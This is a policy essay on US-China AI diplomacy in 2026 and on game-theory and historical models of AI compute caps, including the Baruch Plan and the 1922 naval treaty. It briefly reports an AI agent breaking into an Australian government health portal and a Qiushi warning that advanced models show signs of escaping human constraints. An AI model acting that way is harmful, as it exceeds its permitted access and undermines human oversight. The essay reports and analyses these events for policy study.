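Chinese leaders still acknowledge that AI carries risks. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against them and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". China's cyberspace regulator had updated its safety framework by September. Mint, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that the new version stresses the need to monitor whether the technology could advance beyond people's ability to control it.

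The strongest warning came in November, when the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to a LessWrong post titled *Trump on superintelligence*. An essay in *Qiushi* shows party members which views are acceptable. It does not commit the government to act, but it makes it harder to argue that Beijing regards the whole subject as an American trick.

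Some of the Chinese worry is about American use of AI. Chen Yixin wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking, which endangered China's critical infrastructure. Someone with that fear could equally want limits on American AI or stronger AI for China. The second view seems more common. Mint reports that Chinese AI executives have generally not called for slowing development for safety, and that the government treats AI as a source of economic growth and national power.

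China supports governing AI through the United Nations, but that is not evidence that it would accept a cap on compute. At the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, the Chinese ambassador Jia Guide talked about helping other countries build up their AI and closing the divide between those that have it and those that do not. In the same month, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had promoted (Huanqiu's *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”* (2026)). The main purpose of these efforts is to spread AI more widely, and a compute cap would do the opposite.

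### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in the United States in September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American, and the talks took place within the countries' existing framework for trade negotiations (United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026)). After the visit, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on communications in a military crisis, according to CBS News.

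The published terms contain little detail. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version in two sentences. The White House version is a little longer, but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it left unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other.

The channel's usefulness depends on those details. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use it. He added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on a threshold for passing the news on. A hotline between the two governments is not much use if the company responsible for an incident has not yet told its own government. In June 2026, an OpenAI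 agent broke into an Australian government health data portal, and according to the magazine *Information Age* the Australian government did not hear about it until September.

Both sides had ideas for the November talks. Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, quoted someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short in September and that November would deal with specifics. The article called for the two countries to define a "major risk" and agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side failed to report. Bessent expected the countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published by the Chinese magazine Caixin, similarly suggested that they should next discuss what developers must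 do before releasing a system.

Penalties for failing to report would have been a real step, because nothing the two countries have agreed on AI so far includes any. The round was set for 27 November, and no outcome appears to have become public by early December. McGuire had warned in the autumn that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

### Human control of military decisions

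Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November, agreeing that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites Xinhua's account, in which Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention the military. Perhaps the two leaders did agree on this and Beijing chose not to publicize it, or perhaps Bessent turned a general remark into a specific one.

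Xi and President Biden had affirmed a narrower but firmer understanding in November 2024. They agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The Shenzhen version would cover far more, but it has no text, and nobody has defined a "major" action. A person who approves whatever the computer proposes would still count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone specifies which decisions humans must make.

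Both powers have been warier of similar rules in multilateral declarations. Reuters reported that at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration on how armed forces should use AI, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China declined. The United States had endorsed the texts of the two earlier summits, in 2023 and 2024, while China had endorsed only the first, which was the vaguest.

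Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deding on each one, have moved slowly for similar reasons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin developing international rules. According to the newsletter *The Science Diplomat*, experts have two years to draft a text, and governments left open whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The conference works by consensus, so none of the major powers blocked the decision, which was only to start negotiating.

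### Use, communication and capability

The record of the past two years only partly supports the idea that states accept rules on how they use AI, and on talking to each other about it, sooner than rules on how capable it may become.

| Proposal | What it would govern | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI declaration, February 2026 | Use | Declined | Declined |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Communication | Accepted | Accepted |
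| Paris Call, November 2026 | Testing and communication | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Use | Accepted, by Bessent's account | Accepted, by Bessent's account |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Use | Allowed talks, prefers a non-binding text | Allowed talks |
| Amodei's plan for pacing, September 2026 | Capability | Trump rejected it | Officials criticised it |

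The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the hardest case for the theory to explain. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing of AI "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China were discussing very similar measures with each other at the time, yet neither signed, and nor did Google or Meta. The subject of the rules therefore cannot explain why the two countries stayed out. Each may prefer to deal directly with the only rival that matters to it, and the Trump administration dislikes almost all multilateral rules.

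Whether the major powers accept an agreement seems to depend more on how much it would constrain them than on its subject. The incident channel doesn't require either country to give anything up, and the Shenzhen understanding has no written text that could bind either of them. The major powers drew back even from rules on use when those rules became more specific in A Coruña or threatened to become law in Geneva. The table also has only one row on capability, which records reactions to an essay by a company executive. No government has yet proposed a cap that another could refuse.

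Even so, capability limits are likely to be harder to agree on than limits on use, for a reason separate from how strictly they are drafted. A country that promises not to let AI launch an attack keeps the AI and can break its promise within minutes if a war goes badly. But if it holds back its training for a year, it cannot get that year back by leaving the agreement, and the loss could be permanent if its rival was training in secret.

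## What game theory says about leaving an agreement with a rival

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another, uses a few numbers to represent a state's fear that a rival is training AI in secret. The numbers below are invented, so they illustrate how different motives affect a decision but cannot be used to predict what Washington or Beijing would do.

Suppose the United States and China have agreed on a compute cap, and each must decide whether to keep it or break it without seeing the other's choice. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

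| | China keeps the cap | China breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps the cap** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States breaks the cap** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China keeps the cap, the United States gets 3 for keeping it too and 5 for breaking it. If China breaks the cap, the United States gets 0 for keeping it and 1 for breaking it. The United States therefore gets more by breaking the cap whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So both break the cap and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had kept it.

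This is the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians developed in 1950 at RAND, an American research institute. The agreement can fail even if neither government is hostile or misinformed. The table also explains why governments refuse to sign, since a government that can predict the agreement will fail has little reason to join it.

### Repetition and late detection

A real cap would last for years, so each side could respond to a breach by racing again. In a simple model of this, the payoffs are monthly, and each country keeps the cap until it catches the other breaking it, then abandons it for good. A country that cheats gets 5 a month until the other finds out and 1 a month afterwards. If neither cheats, each gets 3 a month.

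The choice then depends on how long detection takes, which is *L* months, and on how much the government cares about the future. The discount factor *d* is the value today of a payoff one month away, as a fraction of the same payoff now. Keeping the cap is worth 3 / (1 − *d*) in total, and breaking it is worth [5(1 − *d*^*L*) + *d*^*L*] / (1 − *d*). Keeping it is at least as good when

*d*^*L* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

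At *d* = 0.95, the agreement survives a detection delay of up to about 13.5 months. A government with this *d* is fairly impatient, since it values a payoff a year away at 54% of the same payoff today. But *d* can also include the chance that the agreement ends for some other reason, such as a change of president.

If the prize for breaking the agreement alone rises from 5 to 9, the right-hand side becomes 6/8, or 0.75, and the longest tolerable delay falls to about 5.6 months. The table adds cases with a much larger prize and a more patient government.

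| Lone breaker's monthly payoff | Longest tolerable delay, *d* = 0.95 | Longest tolerable delay, *d* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.5 months | 69 months |
| 9 | 5.6 months | 29 months |
| 100 | 12 days | 2 months |

Patient governments are much more likely to keep an agreement, but a large enough gain from breaking it outweighs patience. A government that thinks a short lead in AI would decide its contest with a rival would keep the agreement only if cheating were detected almost immediately.

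Even this calculation favors the agreement, because it assumes that punishment works and the cheat's payoff drops from 5 to 1 as soon as the other side finds out. If a few months' head start gave lasting control, the cheat would keep its 5 and the victim could not punish it. Inspectors would then have to find the breach before the advantage became irreversible.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this problem as a repeated game. The game ends when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Until then, each country earns returns from ordinary AI. If the race for AGI is tempting enough to make countries cheat, they will hold back only if restraint earns them more in the meantime than acceleration would. The extra return they need is proportional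 to (1 − *p*) / *p*, where *p* is the chance that AGI does *not* arrive in a given round. If the chance of arrival rises from 10% to 50% a round, the required extra return rises ninefold. An agreement is therefore weakest when both governments think AGI is close, which is also when they are most likely to want one.

A fixed end date can also undermine a cap. In the last month, neither side can punish a breach afterwards, so both break the cap. Knowing that, they have no reason to keep it in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Real governments may not reason so far ahead, but a pause with a published end date gives each side a reason to prepare for the restart. A cap meant to last for decades can be harder to agree on, because small differences in its terms add up over time and each side may hold out for a better quota before signing.

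Besides improving detection, states can reduce what a country gains by breaking the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares possible agreements by how much the first country to defect would raise its chance of winning the race. An agreement that relies on verification alone may do badly on this measure, because a country that still has all its chips can restart development suddenly and openly.

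### When racing is dangerous for the racer

The payoffs so far leave out the risk that a country that breaks the agreement and races alone might lose control of its own AI. Suppose this risk cuts its payoff from 5 to 2.

| | China keeps the cap | China breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps the cap** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **United States breaks the cap** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* uses these numbers for a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag together or something smaller alone. A country now does best by keeping the cap if the other keeps it and breaking it if the other breaks it. It is a Nash equilibrium for both countries to keep the cap, and also for both to break it, meaning neither can do better by changing its own choice alone.

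If the United States thinks China will keep the cap with probability *q*, keeping it is worth 3*q* and breaking it is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Keeping is at least as good when *q* is 0.5 or more. A government in this position does not want to cheat, but it would leave if it became more than 50% sure that its rival was cheating. Reassurance that the rival is complying would therefore do more to keep it in the agreement than a threat of punishment.

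Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, has this form. They start by assuming, as supporters of a race do, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. If so, a rival that sees the project nearing completion has reason to attack data centres or chip factories before it is finished. Losing control of a system stronger than any army would also be fatal to the country that built it. Even if the builders kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow the democracy the project was supposed to protect. A state that understood these risks would hold back if it expected its rival to do the same.

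Their illustrative payoffs, read the way their text describes them, are 10 each if both sides hold back, 1 each if both race, and, if only one races, 2 for the racer and 0 for the other. With those numbers, holding back is the better choice once the rival is about 11% likely to do the same, compared with 50% in the table above. Nobody has measured the real payoffs, so we can't tell how much trust restraint would take just from calling the race a stag hunt.

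Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a country races to build superintelligence despite fearing it. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it holds back. Because it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it builds. They propose verification and a credible promise by each side to hold back if the other does.

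*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that the prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from catastrophe. For a country that considers catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a country cannot lose to a rival that is holding back.

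The fear of losing still matters because it determines how much the country needs to trust its rival. If losing is as bad as winning is good, as the post assumes, then at exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe the country would have to be certain that its rival was holding back. At a 20% chance, 44% confidence would be enough. An agreement can therefore be "feasible" in the game-theoretic sense and still collapse because of a rumour of cheating.

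The stag-hunt argument is weakest in assuming that leaders believe in the danger. Trump has called it a hoax, and for a leader who thinks so, the payoff for being the only one to break the agreement is still 5. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that an ageing leader might hope superintelligence would cure ageing, and so value winning far more than the country does. Another opponent, whom the post quotes, thinks the winner would take everything before anyone could retaliate, and that a treaty would be almost impossible to enforce.

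In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let one nuclear power disarm another, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect them from networks. If he is right, states have much less reason to race, though Katzke and Futerman also lose part of their case against racing. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a false belief that AI will be decisive could be as destabilising as a true one.

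Abraham and colleagues allow for both kinds of game. In the one-round version of their model, the first country to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If one country accelerates and the other does not, the slower one still wins with probability *x*, which is below a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

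and a coordination game much like the stag hunt when *c* is larger. If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and the slower country has a 30% chance, the dividing line is at *c* = 1.6.

Both countries accelerating is an equilibrium in either case because the model assumes that the full cost *c* applies as soon as one country accelerates. The other then adds no danger by accelerating too, so it might as well improve its chances. If two reckless projects were more dangerous than one, as Abraham and colleagues concede they might be, a frightened country could prefer not to accelerate.

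*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic. Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other's projects, and finds that repeated play, "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first all make it worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time. His result on repetition contradicts the hopeful calculation with detection delays, which assumed that the worst future outcome was a return to racing. If waiting might let the rival become unbeatable, a longer future gives a state more reason to act now.

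### When the rival gains more

The payoffs so far have measured only what a country gets for itself. But Trump's stated reason for not cooperating with China was that the United States was ahead, which suggests that he also cares about the gap between the two countries. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains.

Joseph Grieco, a leading member of the realist school of international relations, expressed it as a formula, which Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on his work, reproduces:

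*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Let *V* be a state's own gain from an agreement, *W* its rival's gain, and *k* how much the state cares about the gap. Suppose a compute cap makes both countries safer but also gives the follower time to catch up, so the leader gains 2 and the follower gains 4. The leader's overall value is *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), or 2 − 2*k*. If *k* is greater than 1, this value is negative, and the leader refuses a deal that would have made it better off.

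Grieco expects *k* to be positive because no world government protects states from each other. The Open University quotes him as writing that states are "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities", because their security depends on those capabilities. A rival that gains more today can later turn that gain into military power or bargaining strength.

A positive *k* also makes an existing agreement more fragile. In the original table, a country that breaks the agreement alone gets 5 and the other country gets 0. Setting *k* at 1 changes those payoffs to 10 and −5. At *d* = 0.95, the longest tolerable detection delay then falls from 13.5 months to 4.9, so inspections that take ten months to detect a breach would be fast enough if both countries cared only about their own payoffs, but too slow if *k* were 1.

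Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that realists had exaggerated the problem. In his account, relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states, but matter much less if the game was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less still with more than two competitors. The last point is little reassurance about AI, because two countries are far ahead of the rest. The point about other games is somewhat more reassuring. In the stag hunt above, both countries keeping the cap remains an equilibrium as long as *k* is below 0.5. But even at a *k* of 0.25, each country must be 75% confident that the other will keep the cap, up from 50%.

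Robert Powell proposed a different explanation, also in 1991. In his model, states worry about relative gains only when a rival could use its gains against them. E-International Relations summarises the idea as saying that cooperation is difficult when war would do little damage and becomes feasible when war would be very destructive. Nuclear weapons would make war between the United States and China extremely destructive, which should keep *k* low. If AI could neutralise those weapons, *k* would rise sharply, so Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike bear on this argument too.

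Grieco answered both critics in their joint article, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993). He said that Snidal had used assumptions that avoided the realist argument, and that Powell had left out other reasons for states to care about gaps in gains. Snidal responded with a further proof, and Powell defended his approach. For AI, Powell's version seems the most useful of the three because it makes *k* depend on something governments can change. A limit that stopped either side from weaponizing an AI lead would give both less reason to fear a gap.

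### Promises that may not outlast a shift in power

An agreement that both countries now favor can still fail because one of them will later be stronger. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, traces it to the absence of any authority above states, which means they "cannot guarantee that they will adhere to their promises".

Suppose the prize for leading in AI is worth 10, and each country loses 0.5 to the expense and danger of racing for it. The leader has a 70% chance of winning a race today, so racing is worth 6.5 to the leader and 2.5 to the follower. Both would prefer a settlement that gave the leader 7 and the follower 3.

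Now suppose the settlement lets the follower catch up before anyone collects the prize. Once the two are level, racing is worth 4.5 to each of them, so the follower will no longer accept 3 and can demand at least 4.5. That leaves the leader at most 5.5. The leader can foresee this and refuses the settlement, because racing now is worth 6.5 to it. The follower's government may sincerely promise never to reopen the terms, but it cannot bind a later government that is strong enough to reopen them.

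The deal fails because the follower's gain in bargaining power, worth 2, is larger than the 1 that the two countries together save by not racing. If each of them lost 1.5 by racing, they would together save 3 by not racing, and the deal would hold. Fear of AI can therefore help with the commitment problem too, if both sides share it.

The follower faces this problem too. If a cap limits chips but not research, the leader might use that time to improve its algorithms and then leave the agreement with a bigger advantage than before. A follower that expected this would want to keep racing, even if it believed what the leader said about its present intentions.

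### What models of the AI race add

The best-known formal model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) and predates the current rivalry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. Each team also has a level of enmity towards the others, from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster).

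When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For two completely hostile teams with capabilities between 0 and 2, the model gives a 42% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to 23%, while having five completely hostile teams instead of two raises it to 67%.

More surprisingly, knowing more can increase the risk. With the same two hostile teams, the chance of disaster is 33% if each knows only its own capability and zero if neither knows even that. Teams that discover they are close in capability cut safety to get ahead. This complicates arms control, because inspectors checking a cap would also learn something about each side's progress.

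Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, trace that result to the older model's extreme assumption that a team with the slightest advantage always wins. When they added luck, openness about capabilities often became safer than secrecy, because teams that learned they were far apart competed less. Close rivals still had reason to cut corners on safety. When the model also allowed the loser's AI to cause a disaster, the danger generally grew as the loser's carelessness mattered more, partly because each side relied on the other's precautions.

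Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a ban on superintelligence would be in a country's own interest. Two countries choose once between pausing and racing, and a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The main variable is the cost of that catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. For two evenly matched countries that expect the winner to take everything and have little doubt about who would win from a given lead, the formulas give these results:

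| Cost of catastrophe, relative to a safe win | What the two countries do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

A government that took a 15% chance of extinction seriously would surely put the harm above 8.9, and according to this model it would then stop alone. Neither the United States nor China has stopped, so either their leaders do not believe the risk is that high, or they give it a very different weight from the one used in the model.

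With a wider gap, the country behind becomes the obstacle to a mutual pause. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, and a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses while the follower races, because the follower has little chance of winning otherwise. In 2026 the leader is publicly refusing to slow down, which fits a low estimate of the danger better than this case.

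Roussel and colleagues admit their model has only one round and gives both countries the same view of the risk. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. They think official concern has been growing and might make a moratorium rational sooner than most people assume. Their evidence is mainly petitions, polls and government actions from 2023 to 2025, before Trump's refusals in September 2026.

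### An agreement that weakens with time

The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) comes closest to addressing when a state would leave. In its scenario, the leader and a follower six months behind both pause their AI research but keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but the longer the pause lasts, the faster the follower could close it by restarting in secret. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. After a year of the pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7.

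The leader must detect the restart within that time and resume its own programme. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 for an unanswered breakout, 1 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances. With these payoffs, a 32% chance of detection in time is enough to deter a breakout, although a country that tried one anyway would succeed 68% of the time at that detection rate.

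As the available time shrinks, keeping the same chance of detection requires more intensive monitoring, which costs more. Eventually monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement, which happens after 18.9 months in Gan's main example. If the two countries also verify that they are doing the same safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting.

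The general pattern in this result is more believable than the dates. Gan calls the payoffs and monitoring costs illustrative, and he assumes that the follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader. In his simulation, the leader still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first, even if it waits until the end of a three-year pause to restart. But the mechanism requires only that stocks of chips keep growing, so a pause on training would probably need a limit on chips as well.

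Gan's model also includes an effect missing from the stag hunt, which is that two governments terrified of AI would find it easier to promise restraint but harder to threaten each other with a return to racing. When Gan replaces his assumed risks with those from his simulation, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than join such a race, even after catching the follower cheating. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, but rising monitoring costs end the agreement soon after month ten.

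Countries with similar computing power have less time to react. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement between them could not begin at Gan's normal monitoring cost, but it could at half that cost. Unequal stakes also shorten the agreement. If the leader would keep 55% of the control over AI instead of half, both under the agreement and in an open race, the last workable month falls from 18.9 to 10.8. Terms that favour the leader give the follower a stronger reason to cheat, because it has less to gain from complying and more to gain from a successful breakout.

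## Treaties refused or left because they fixed a ranking

At least twice, a state has refused or left an arms agreement that would have kept it weaker than a rival for some time. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for controlling atomic energy that would have left the United States with the only atomic bombs until the controls were working. In 1934 Japan gave notice to end a naval treaty that allowed it three tons of battleship for every five that the United States had. Both countries complained that the agreement would freeze the gap between them and the United States, and Chinese commentators make the same complaint about AI.

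### What the United States offered in 1946

On 14 June 1946, when the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission first met, only the United States had atomic bombs. In a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant making dangerous amounts of nuclear fuel, and license and inspect other atomic work. Once these controls were working and countries had agreed on punishments for violators, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stockpile and share what it knew about production.

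Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto a punishment, because what arms controllers now call breakout would leave little time for debate. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Most of the plan came from a report by a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and a panel of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the report proposed that the authority spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would hold them all if the system collapsed. Baruch added the punishments and the ban on vetoes, and left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

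The order of the steps caused the most trouble. The authority would begin by surveying raw materials, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium supplies while the United States was still making bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped partway after giving up very little. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made the same criticism to President Truman that July. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that under the plan it would have to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

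Baruch never said when the United States would give up its atomic bombs. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, found no date in his speech or in the memoranda that followed it. Truman had written to Baruch that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world was unable to arm.

The Americans had a serious reason for wanting controls first. Vannevar Bush, the government's leading science adviser, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If the Americans gave up the bomb in one step, the Soviets would be stronger. Any order of steps would therefore have left one country exposed for a while, and neither trusted the other enough to go first.

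### Why the Soviet Union refused

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order five days later. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand). A committee would work out how to check compliance, and the Security Council veto would stay. At the end of July, Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to *Atomic Energy* (Papers Past). Under his plan, the United States would have lost its advantage before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

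Soviet officials openly objected to the ranking, and their account of the Baruch Plan was fairly accurate. In October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. The party newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the transition.

Soviet records suggest that Stalin would have refused even a fairer plan. According to the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In November 1946 Molotov cabled Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they left out international control, and suggested adding inspection bodies under the Security Council. Stalin agreed two days later. Holloway thinks Stalin and Molotov wanted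 a coherent alternative that would deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, and doubts that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

Other motives could also explain the Soviet refusal. Inspectors could have found Soviet atomic sites for American bombers to attack, and foreigners travelling freely might have weakened Stalin's hold on the country. One of the delegation's scientific advisers expected that any international authority would really be American. The Soviet Union was outnumbered on the commission. On 30 December 1946, the commission adopted its report, based largely on Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*).

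The talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test. By then the negotiators had also discussed production quotas, which are a closer parallel to a compute cap. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, from the University of Maryland Digital Archive, describes a draft directive of November 1948 that told the Soviet delegation quotas were useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

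### Whether any version could have succeeded

Historians disagree about how much was lost. Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, suggests that the Cold War might never have happened if Acheson had succeeded. Acheson's version was less provocative than Baruch's because it left out the punishments and the quarrel over the veto. But Acheson wrote in his covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the authority opened, so *Pravda* could have asked the same question about it.

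Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko are much more pessimistic. According to a 2009 Times Higher Education review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, they argue that news of Soviet atomic spying made it politically suicidal for Truman to trust Moscow with the bomb, and that neither country could accept even a 1% chance that the other would cheat. Each would therefore have needed to be more than 99% confident in its rival, compared with 50% in the stag hunt described earlier.

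Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more causes than were necessary to produce it. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his country's survival. They doubt that better diplomacy could have solved this problem, and think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two countries with equal forces, which could have made a symmetrical bargain. The pessimists have the better case, because the evidence about Stalin's intentions weakens any argument that a more generous American offer would have succeeded. That evidence is also a reason not to blame the failure mainly on the fixed ranking.

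### The naval ratio of 1922

Japan accepted an unequal naval limit and later abandoned it. In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building expensive battleships, and the navy was taking nearly a third of the Japanese government's budget. Together with France and Italy, they signed a treaty in Washington on 6 February 1922 (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). It set long-term ceilings for battleships and battlecruisers of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The ratio between the United States, Britain and Japan was therefore 5:5:3.

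Japan's navy had wanted 70% of the American total instead of 60%. Its planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need about one and a half times the defender's strength. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70% and 1.67 times at 60%, so by the navy's own theory Japan could survive a war at the higher percentage but would lose one at the lower.

Japan got limits on bases in return for accepting 60%. Article XIX, as printed by the National Library of New Zealand, froze fortifications and naval bases at their existing level in specified territories, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong but not Hawaii or Singapore. An American fleet would therefore have to fight far from a well-defended port. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the Americans had wanted scrapped.

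The Japanese delegation was split over whether this was a good bargain. Navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led it, thought that Japan could not afford a race against a much richer country, so a ratio would hold the Americans back more than it held back Japan. His naval adviser, Katō Kanji (no relation), argued that because a rich country could expand its fleet quickly in a war, the poorer one needed a larger fleet in peacetime. The minister prevailed, but the historian Sadao Asada traces the later struggle inside the navy to this disagreement.

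### How the bargain wore away

The treaty capped total tonnage only for battleships and aircraft carriers. A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but a country could build any number of them. The navies promptly competed in building cruisers of almost exactly that size. Japan also designed a small carrier, the *Ryūjō*, to stay below 10,000 tons, because lighter carriers did not count towards its quota. Aircraft were improving so fast that the battleship ratio became a poorer measure of naval strength every year. The drafters had expected some of this and provided for a conference on technical developments after eight years.

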